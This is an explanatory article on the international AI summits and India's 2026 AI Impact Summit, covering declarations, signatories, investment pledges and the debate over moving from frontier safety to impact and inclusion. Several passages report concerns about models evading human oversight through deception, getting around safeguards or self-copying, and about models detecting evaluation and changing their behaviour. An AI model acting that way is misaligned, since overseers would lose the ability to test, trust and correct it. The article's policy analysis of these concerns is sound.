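# India's 2026 AI Impact Summit and the move of the AI summits from safety to impact and inclusion

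## The AI summits before New Delhi

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, and the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

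The summits' names reflect a change of subject. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) describe a safety vision that "diluted over time" as the focus moved to action and then to impact. They also point out that the summits do not feed into traditional multilateral processes, which gives hosts considerable freedom. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that a summit's success depends on its host's commitment, resources and priorities.

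### Terms and texts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 may be unremarkable a few years later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses a slightly wider definition that includes some narrow systems, built for one kind of task, if they could do comparable harm.

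A summit declaration is a text that governments endorse, or "sign", at a summit. Signing creates a political expectation but no legal duty. When the EU's member governments approved the Paris text, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) recorded it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

A frontier-risk commitment is a public promise by a state or company to assess, limit or refuse to accept severe dangers from frontier AI. The summit texts contain more acknowledgements of such dangers than commitments to act on them.

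An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The UK announced the first one in the week before the Bletchley summit. A minister told Parliament that the institute would give the public sector the ability to do its own safety testing and research.

The first three summits produced four main declarations, and no two have the same list of endorsers.

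| Declaration | Date | Endorsers | India | China | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris Statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | Yes | No |

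### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK deliberately kept the first summit small. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a gathering of a few countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives who had already thought about the subject. More than 150 people came. The guest list, *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations*, includes governments, universities, the RAND Corporation and the Mozilla Foundation. According to the UK's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the purpose was to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely.

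The countries that endorsed the declaration saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from frontier models. People could misuse the models deliberately, and the signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Harm could also come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour follows what people want from it. A poorly aligned and very capable system might act in ways its operators did not choose and could not easily correct. The signatories thought the risks were hard to predict partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

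India and China both endorsed this language. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists India among the endorsing countries and presents China's agreement alongside the US and the EU as a first. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not endorse the language until October 2024.

The governments' commitments were weaker than their warnings about the risks. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", so each country would write its own. They said companies developing frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. No government accepted a risk threshold or a compulsory test. The more concrete results were a plan to meet again in 2024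 and a report on the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

The first declaration also covered development. Its signatories wanted AI to support health, education and food security, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. These passages were secondary to the frontier agenda, but a later host that wanted to discuss access and development could cite them.

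On the second day a smaller group met to discuss how governments and developers would test models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India and China had endorsed the declaration the day before but were not in this group.

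### Seoul, May 2024

At Bletchley Park, South Korea agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France was to hold the next full meeting. The Korean event grew into a two-day summit, with an online session for leaders followed by an in-person meeting of ministers. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the summit's priorities as safety, innovation and inclusivity. The agenda was therefore already widening half a year after Bletchley, with the UK as co-host.

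*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes the summit's two declarations, which other accounts sometimes conflate. The difference is important for India.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May. The same ten countries and the EU had discussed testing at Bletchley Park. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia had been invited, and that China had not. The declaration does not list India either. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and supported creating more AI safety institutes. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety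 Science* (2024), they affirmed the importance of working together on the science. The UK government said in a press release that a network of institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor safety incidents.

India did sign the second text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted on 22 May. Its opening paragraph lists India but not China. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* also leaves China off the list of signatories, though it confirms that Chinese representatives attended in person and took part in that day's safety discussions. Attendance is a poor guide to who signed. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 20 governments, including China, but omits eight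 countries that signed the ministerial statement, Kenya and Chile among them.

The ministers were more specific about severe risk than the Bletchley signatories had been. They recognised that a frontier model could pose such a risk if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. The word "propensity" meant that the description covered what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. India thus endorsed a fuller description of loss of control than it had six months earlier.

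The governments also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without adequate protections. Their stated ambition was to have proposals ready for consideration before the French summit. This was the clearest frontier-risk commitment governments had made in the series, because it specified what they would produce and by when. The wording was still loose. The ministers wrote of a plan and an "ambition", although the British press release presented it as an agreement to develop *shared* thresholds. Companies had gone further the day before, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

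The rest of the statement covered themes that the Paris and New Delhi summits later took up. Ministers wanted small firms, universities and individuals to have easier access to AI resources. They also backed joint research with developing countries and called for AI development to reflect linguistic and cultural diversity.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit together. An Indian official, Singh, and a French official, Verdier, led the working group on governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes seven months of meetings before the summit with 29 states, companies and other organisations. The summit was far larger than Bletchley, with participants from more than 100 countries. Two days of science events and a cultural weekend preceded the high-level meetings of 10 and 11 February.

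The Paris summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The English text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) sets out six priorities. The first is making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. The other five concern trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, the future of work, sustainability and international coordination. Like the earlier summits, Paris dealt only with civil uses of AI.

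Three parts of this agenda had far more space than before. The first was public-interest AI, which serves the public as a whole and is not left to commercial demand. Nine founding countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile, launched a platform to support shared data, open tools and technical assistance. The second was sustainability. Participants discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits and welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. Separately, the UN Environment Programme announced that it had started a coalition on AI's environmental effects with France and another UN agency. The third was access. In a speech published by the United Nations, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the summit against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

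Frontier risk received much less attention. One short paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The future work it mentions is on information integrity and transparency. There is no mention of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss by this date, or of a new date for them.

Critics had noticed the gap before the summit opened. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reproduced a draft of 30 January and compared it with the earlier texts. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the draft a "wasted opportunity". Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks but found the public-interest platform "promising". The criticism also applies to the final version, which barely differs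 from the draft except that it fills in the number of participating countries. EU governments had approved the text by 6 February, so there was little left to negotiate in Paris.

Whether this was a loss depends partly on one's view of the earlier agenda. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that the Bletchley and Seoul undertakings covered a narrow range of future risks and offered much less on labour, competition or children's safety online. That is a fair case for a wider agenda, but it does not explain why the work on thresholds disappeared, since a longer list of priorities could have included it. Transformer attributed the omission to the organisers, noting that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

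The number of signatories often causes confusion because the official lists differ. The French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and the Canadian copy matches it. An English release with the same date, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries. It lists Estonia twice, leaves out Cambodia and adds bodies such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. Late additions may explain some of the difference, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French presidency was open to more countries signing.

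By the count of 58, about twice as many countries endorsed the Paris text as had endorsed Bletchley's, though it asked less of frontier developers. African signatories rose from three to seven, and China, which had signed at Bletchley but endorsed neither Seoul text, signed again. Six of the original 28 countries did not sign, including the US and the UK, home to several of the companies that had discussed model testing at Bletchley Park.

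### India's selection as the next host

The Embassy of India in Paris reports in *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, used his opening address to call for global standards to address risks and build trust. He added that governance also meant promoting innovation and ensuring access, especially for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. In response to the fear that machines might surpass human intelligence, Modi (2025) said that only humans hold "the key to our collective future".

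In *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, Modi asked for an existing international body, the Global Partnership on AI, to include more of the Global South, and then said, "India would be happy to host the next Summit." President Emmanuel Macron's office confirmed India as the next host the same day, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025). France welcomed the choice on 12 February in a joint statement with India, published by the Embassy of India, Paris (2025).

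## What India meant by "impact", and the argument for it

Indian officials used "impact" to mean measurable benefits from using AI, above all in developing countries. In *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published eight days before the summit opened, the government's Press Information Bureau promised "a transition from dialogue to delivery", with outcomes that countries could measure.

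India's ambassador to the United States, Vinay Mohan Kwatra, had presented the idea in January at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. According to the transcript, *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (Brookings, 2026), he credited the earlier summits with laying the groundwork on safety and ethics. He wanted the New Delhi summit to move from commitments to outcomes, from principles to practice, and from separate national strategies to progress that countries could benchmark. He took it as settled that AI would have large effects, but saw it as an open question which parts of society would benefit more and which less.

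### Impact compared with safety, action and investment

Under a safety agenda, governments usually ask what harm a model could do and how they or its developer could prevent it. Under an impact agenda, they ask whether the health, income or schooling of the people using it has improved. The two goals are compatible, but a system can meet one without the other. A crop-advice service that helped millions of farmers would count as impact even if its underlying model could also help someone attack a power grid. A model that passed every test for dangerous capabilities would have little impact in India if it worked badly in Hindi.

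India's "impact" differs less from the "action" of the Paris summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, interpreted "action" as AI adoption. By the New Delhi summit, the organising frame had become "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes", according to *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026). India added the development outcomes. A hospital that installs a diagnostic tool has adopted AI, but the tool has an impact only if patients do better.

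The summit also aimed to promote investment, which is different from impact because a pledge to build a data centre is an input, and its benefits may be small or go to people elsewhere. Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, said in an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) that one of the summit's three goals was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". The other two were to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. An official background document from the Press Information Bureau likewise expected the summit to help make India a global hub for AI.

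The organisers only partly met the standard implied by the word "measurable". Most of the figures in the Press Information Bureau's account of the chakras measure capacity or use: 38,000 graphics processors for training and running models, 7,400 datasets, and more than 9.5 million questions answered by a chatbot for farmers. The figure closest to an outcome is a productivity gain of "up to 30–50%" from farm advisory tools in parts of two Indian states, but the bureau gives no baseline and no comparison with farmers who did not use the tools. It also names no measure that other governments could use to judge whether the summit had worked.

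### Sutras, chakras and organisers

The organisers arranged the programme in two layers with Sanskrit names. One layer consisted of three "sutras", or guiding principles: People, Planet and Progress. The People sutra covered rights, access to services and fair distribution of benefits. Planet covered energy-efficient AI and using AI against climate change. Progress covered economic growth, which the summit's website (IndiaAI, *About Summit*) linked to health, education, governance and agriculture. Kwatra explained the People theme through training data, which he thought should reflect a society's cultural diversity so that developers could remove bias before releasing a model.

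Seven working groups, called "chakras" (wheels), were supposed to turn the themes into policies and projects. More than 100 countries took part in them.

| Chakra | Stated focus |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Training, and help for workers whose jobs change |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI designed for diverse communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
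| Science | Research with AI, and wider sharing of the results |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses less energy and fewer resources |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to computing power, data and infrastructure |
| AI for Economic Development and Social Good | Productivity and development across the economy |

The Atlantic Council objected to this layout before the summit, arguing that safety is essential to the other chakras and should not be one optional theme among several. A health service or farm adviser that runs on an AI model depends on that model's reliability, so the group on economic development and social good, which dealt with such uses, could not leave reliability entirely to the safety group.

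India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology led the organisation of the summit, as Gregory Allen noted in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). Its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was the summit's main spokesman, and Singh was both a senior ministry official and head of the IndiaAI Mission. The ministry's choice of guests did not suggest hostility to safety research. Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025) lists Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control over AI, among those at the September 2025 launch.

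### Scale and pledges

The summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and drew about 600,000 people, according to ministry figures in LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes With Landmark Global Declarations* (2026). The Bletchley Park summit had a little over 150 attendees, but the Indian total includes visitors to a large public exhibition. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, roughly the same as in Paris, so the growth was mostly in public attendance. The government also collected 250,946 personal pledges on responsible AI within 24 hours, which the official magazine New India Samachar (2026) celebrated as a Guinness World Record.

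On the fifth day Vaishnaw announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and another $20 billion in venture capital, as Bhui reported in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. The ministry's summary of 2 March gave a lower figure for expected investment, over $200 billion. Vaishnaw had also spoken of up to $200 billion over two years, in Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The totals may cover different periods, since a pledge can take a decade to spend.

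Two Indian conglomerates account for most of the money. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm Jio pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable power, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). If both companies spread their spending evenly, they would spend about $50 billion in the first two years, so most of a two-year total of $200 billion would have to come from other investors.

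The investments in New India Samachar's list total $251 billion, and Reliance and Adani account for more than four-fifths of that. Not all of the total is new money that the summit attracted, since the list includes Google's $15 billion project in Visakhapatnam, which the Press Information Bureau had mentioned before the summit opened.

Foreign companies made smaller announcements. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, Blackstone led a $600 million investment in the Indian cloud company Neysa, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru. Some of the policymakers Nolan spoke to thought the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. The pledges are good evidence of commercial interest in India, but they do not yet show impact in the organisers' sense, because the data centres still have to be built and used.

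### Why the organisers changed the emphasis

Singh gave the most direct explanation, telling Transformer that discussions had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". He still accepted that risks existed, and cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence. He said the safety and security of frontier models would "remain on the table", with a working group assigned to the subject. Vaishnaw similarly told reporters that countries needed a broad consensus on using AI for social good, beyond regulation.

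Narendra Modi went further in the opening address, published as PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He divided the world into people who speak only of fear in AI and people who see "fortune" in it, and placed India in the second group. This division suited a host seeking investors, but it leaves out anyone who expects both large benefits and severe dangers. India and the other countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration had taken that position, as did Modi earlier in the speech, when he compared AI with nuclear power, which has done great harm and great good.

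Modi's remedy was for people to direct AI. He set out a vision under the acronym MANAV, a word for "human", whose five parts are ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessibility and legal validity. He compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route while the driver decides where to go. The comparison suits a chatbot that gives advice, but it fits less well with the Bletchley signatories' worry that people could lose control of AI.

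Modi did take up that worry later the same day. In PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he cited the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up all the world's resources. He concluded that clear human values must guide AI and that people must set its direction. He also asked companies to replace the "black box" with a "glass box", meaning safety rules that outsiders can see and verify. These remarks show that the Indian government understood the case for frontier safety. In these remarks, Modi did not say who would check the glass box or what would happen to a company that failed.

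He also argued for openness. He said some countries and companies wanted to develop AI confidentially as a strategic asset, whereas India wanted AI to be a "Global Common Good", with shared code that many young people could make safer. He was taking one side of an old dispute. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) describes the disagreement at Bletchley between supporters of open models, who feared concentrating AI in a few companies, and supporters of tighter control, who thought some models were too dangerous to release without restrictions.

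Lele and Pradhan, who work at an Indian defence research institute, also give a reason for the turn to practice that the politicians did not spell out. Organisations published 61 documents on AI ethics in 2018 alone, and the OECD, UNESCO and the G20 later endorsed further principles. Few of these texts included any means of enforcement. A host could reasonably prefer results to more principles. But the same history could equally support a summit on enforcement, including enforcement of the promises about frontier risk.

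### The argument and its premises

None of the organisers set out the case for impact step by step. Their statements, put together, suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Most countries will use frontier models and will not build them.
2. For these countries the nearest loss is exclusion from AI's benefits.
3. A global forum should serve most of its members.
4. Severe risks are less pressing than governments feared in 2023.

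If all four hold, a global summit should spend most of its time on access and benefit, and less on frontier risk.

It is hard to dispute that most countries will be users of AI. According to Nolan, the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and Transformer calls them the only two countries able to develop frontier models. India is building its own models, but Kwatra said they would serve India's particular needs and not necessarily match the largest American ones.

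Dependence on foreign models is as much a reason to want frontier-risk commitments as it is to want access. A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen can cross borders regardless of who built the model that helped create it. A country without frontier developers also has less power over them, because it cannot inspect their laboratories or write the laws of their home countries. An international safety commitment may be the best protection it can get. Ministers and experts made a version of this point in New Delhi. In a session on safety coordination, they discussed how developing economies could act together and avoid remaining "rule-takers", according to the government's own summary in Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026).

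People outside the Indian government support the claim about exclusion. Transformer, which criticized the summit's breadth, accepts that most developing countries worry more about access to AI than about catastrophe. The poorest users have the least choice of models and often cannot use AI in their own language. But a small chance of a very severe harm can matter more than a likely delay in a benefit, and a government has to prepare for both.

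Inclusion can also hurt countries, because one impact of AI could be job losses, which access alone would not prevent. The heads of Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and HCL Technologies, three of India's largest IT companies, joined a panel on whether AI agents would disrupt the software business. Another session asked whether AI would widen economic divides. Singh hoped that companies would share data on how people use their models, so that governments could plan retraining. Transformer doubted that retraining would be nearly enough if AI kept improving at the pace many expect.

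Whether a forum should serve most of its members depends on what other forums already do. A country might reasonably want one meeting on development and another on dangerous models. Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series*, written before the Paris summit, that the summits needed a distinct role and should focus mainly on advanced AI. The United Nations, the G20 and the OECD were already discussing AI in general. On this view, a summit can serve all its members by handling a problem that other bodies neglect, even if few members would have ranked it first.

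The summits do, however, give developing countries access to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which is hard to get elsewhere. The United Nations can give developing countries a vote, but it cannot easily bring these executives into the same building as those countries' ministers. Such access is useful to a country that wants cheaper computing power or better language coverage.

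The fourth premise is the weakest. Singh was right that no catastrophe had followed Bletchley, but the signatories in 2023 had not forecast one within two years. They were concerned about frontier models, which change, so a safe record with the models of 2024 is weak evidence that the models of 2026 are safe. In the week before Transformer published its article, Anthropic and OpenAI had both warned that they could not rule out serious risks from their newest models, even though they have commercial reasons to reassure customers.

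Testing may also be less reassuring than it once was. The Atlantic Council pointed out that a model may detect that it is being evaluated and adjust its output, so a good result does not guarantee the same behaviour in use. At the summit, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, heard people discussing dangers "with greater urgency than ever". By July, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) had described rapid advances in frontier capabilities since early 2025. The evidence from 2026 counts against Singh's premise, although it does not show how likely a disaster is.

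Of the argument's premises, only the belief that the dangers of frontier AI had receded would support giving them less attention. The others support adding access and development to the agenda. India said that frontier safety remained on the agenda, which suggests the organisers did not fully rely on that belief.

### The dilution objection

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, a group that brings policymakers and researchers together on AI governance, told Transformer before the summit that he worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would look at seven chakras and recommend pushing one thing, or maybe two. The worry is about scarce attention, since ministers spend only a few hours together, their officials can negotiate only so many texts, and a host has limited influence to use on reluctant companies and governments.

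South Korea and the UK added innovation and inclusion to the agenda in Seoul, and Lele and Pradhan consider it fair to say that this diluted the first summit's focus. But Seoul still produced the plan for risk thresholds and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so the broader agenda did not push out frontier risk. Paris also had a broader agenda, and there the thresholds disappeared. The hosts' priorities probably explain more of this difference than the number of topics does. The UK, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had started the series to discuss safety.

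Some critics thought the summit had given less attention to development as well as safety. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes New Delhi as continuing Paris's move away from governance and towards innovation and national AI champions, with sessions on solidarity and societal impact sidelined. By contrast, notes to a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describe a guest who had attended all four summits. The guest recalled conversations in the convention centre about crop yields, public services and jobs, and denied that these diluted the safety agenda. Both accounts are impressions of a very large event and could be accurate about different parts of it. If the Brookings account is closer to the truth, the argument for impact is a poor defence of the summit, since the time taken from safety went to commerce.

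### The two-track proposal

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed separating the two agendas by dividing the summits into two tracks. The memo has about thirty authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Miailhe and researchers from Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutions, though not every author endorsed every recommendation. It came out a week before the Paris summit, so it was a response to the direction France had chosen, not to India's plans.

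Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI, which the memo defines as systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones available. A core group of countries would take part, perhaps with leading AI companies as observers. The memo suggests choosing these countries by criteria such as their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. Track 2 would invite many more countries to discuss how AI could serve the public. The memo recommends that governments concentrate their political effort on Track 1 if they want to negotiate a declaration.

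Velasco and colleagues considered simpler designs. A summit on safety alone could make faster progress, but many countries would find it too negative. A summit on every AI topic would include more people but could drift into disputes over matters such as social media. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which they think succeeded partly because its scope was clear. They admit that a separate track for advanced AI might divide the field artificially.

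Velasco told Transformer more bluntly that she doubted an AI superpower had any incentive to discuss national security with countries far behind it in AI development. If a new model in a particular facility showed signs of "rogue behavior", she said, it would not make sense to discuss the details with every government in the world.

The suggested members of Track 1 were the EU and 15 countries: the ten that discussed model testing at Bletchley Park, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. India would have gained a seat it lacked in 2023, joining the core group as an AI power while claiming to speak for countries outside it. The proposal therefore does not fit a simple division between rich countries and India.

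No African or Latin American country is on the list, and the exclusion goes beyond the talks on dangerous models. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host a summit, and they would also choose the host, which would set the agenda for Track 2. A steering committee of Track 1 members would run the series and could propose guests for Track 2. Switzerland, which is due to hold the next summit in 2027, is not on the list either. Giving Track 1 countries fewer powers would keep most of the benefit, since experts can discuss a dangerous model in private without controlling who hosts the public meeting.

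A small group would not guarantee agreement. The United States and China could each refuse to share sensitive information with the other, let alone with Spain or the Netherlands. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI, according to Nolan. Velasco's question about incentives therefore applies within Track 1 too. The proposal would remove the obstacle of group size but not the rivalry between the two main AI powers.

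### Legitimacy, awareness and a forum for a crisis

Supporters of a broad summit answer the dilution objection partly on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that people affected by AI should have a say in its governance. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) welcomes the wider range of participants in New Delhi, where the group and an Indian research centre brought together close to 50 academics and civil society leaders, mostly from developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* contrasts a G7 meeting of leaders and technology executives with a UN scientific panel established by all 193 member states. Safety specialists have made similar criticisms of their own field. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that AI safety had historically done a poor job of including the Global South.

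Legitimacy has practical value because governments are more likely to apply rules they helped to write. But it is easier to obtain when a text requires little of its signatories, as the long list of them in Paris suggests. The case for a broad forum would be stronger if such a forum could get wide support for a demanding commitment.

Spreading awareness is a more modest aim. Several people told Transformer that a large summit could make officials comfortable with discussing frontier risk, including officials who would never attend a specialist meeting. Miailhe worked on this in New Delhi, where his organisation held a closed-door briefing on safety. He called the summit a turning point for India and the Global South, as CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported, so he evidently did not think dilution made the event useless. But awareness does not lead to commitments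 by itself. Brakel complained that child safety, national security and loss of control were all discussed in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome".

The last reply comes from an international governance expert, unnamed in Transformer, who valued the summit mainly because another would follow it. If something terrible happened in, say, 2029, governments would be glad to have a regular meeting at which to respond. The New Delhi summit gave this argument some support by bringing the United States back. The United States had refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the Indian declaration, which Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) treats as a sign that it may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. China also endorsed the declaration. A narrower summit with stronger demands might have lost one or both countries.

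In an emergency, however, governments would also need officials who knew one another, some shared understanding of the models involved, and staff who remembered what earlier summits had agreed. Velasco and colleagues found in July 2026 that each host still set the agenda and that the series still relied on an ad hoc secretariat. They again argued for two tracks and asked for a more durable secretariat, with technical meetings between summits, so that work on frontier AI would continue whatever theme the next host chose.

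## What "inclusion" meant: access, public digital systems and sovereignty

The case for a broad summit's legitimacy depends on whom it brings in and what they get. In New Delhi, officials and their supporters used "inclusion" for at least four goals: more governments in the discussions; wider access to the computing power, data and models used to build AI; AI services that reach people whom public services had missed; and services that work in those people's languages and cultures.

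Progress on one of these goals does not guarantee progress on the others. A minister can sign a declaration while the country's universities have no processors to train a model, and a clinic can rely on a diagnostic tool that nobody in the country can inspect. *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper on countries outside the AI frontier, makes a simpler distinction between a say in governing AI and access to its capabilities.

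The summit produced something for each goal, although the match is rough.

| Goal | Main product | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More countries taking part | New Delhi declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| Access to computing power, data and models | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 25 countries and organisations |
| More people reached by services | Global AI Impact Commons | More than 80 case studies from over 30 countries |
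| Languages and cultures | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, and company pledges on multilingual testing | 20 countries and UNICEF, and 13 companies |

The first row shows the clearest gain. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists twelve African countries as endorsers, up from seven in Paris and three at Bletchley Park. Nigeria and South Africa are not among them. Kenya and Egypt also helped India lead the working group on AI resources, which gave them more influence over the summit's products than signing the text would have.

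South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, argues that earlier high-level AI events had marginalised many of these countries' priorities and that the New Delhi summit put them at the centre. That is a fair description of the agenda, but it is harder to apply to the declaration, which does not contain the word "inclusion". The section corresponding to the "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" working group is headed "Access for Social Empowerment". The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) treats the omission of "inclusivity" as a sign of unresolved disagreement among the signatories.

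The fuller language remained in the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, a voluntary platform whose founders wanted wider opportunities "across languages, abilities, genders, geographies, and cultures". The declaration's signatories took note of its development but did not repeat this list. About five times as many countries endorsed the declaration as joined the alliance.

### How digital public infrastructure works

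India was confident that it could bring AI to large numbers of people partly because of its digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems on which government agencies and private firms build services. The two best known are Aadhaar, for identity, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), for payments.

A farmer who is owed a government subsidy might use both Aadhaar and UPI. Aadhaar links a 12-digit number to the farmer's fingerprints, iris scans and basic details. A bank can check the farmer's identity against this record and open an account without collecting a file of paper documents. The government then pays the subsidy into the account. UPI connects the account to an app on the farmer's phone. The farmer can use the app to pay a shopkeeper who has a different bank and app, because every participating bank follows the same rules for exchanging payments.

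Each new service can use the existing identity and payment systems, so a small company does not have to build its own. The systems also become more useful as more people join. At the summit, about 80% of payments in the food court went through UPI. But many services depend on the same system, so a person whom the identity check fails to recognise may lose access to several at once.

Indian officials have continued to cite DPI as evidence for their approach to AI. In September 2026, Ambassador Kwatra told a forum in Seattle that Indians had accepted DPI because it produced results they could use, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). He gave the example of a small grocer who would pay 300 rupees a month for AI only if it did something useful for the shop. The example illustrates demand more than public infrastructure, since a private company could sell the grocer the same service.

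### From payments to processors

In a December 2025 white paper, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser proposed treating computing power, datasets and models as digital public goods. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India, the government would start with common descriptions of datasets and common rules for requesting them. It would then let users work with data held in several places and coordinate the exchange of computing capacity.

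The largest part already in operation is the IndiaAI Mission's pool of graphics processors (GPUs). Vaishnaw described it as a public good offered at low rates, according to ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment*. He said the government would add 20,000 GPUs to the existing 38,000, for a total of 58,000. The government's target is 100,000 by the end of 2026.

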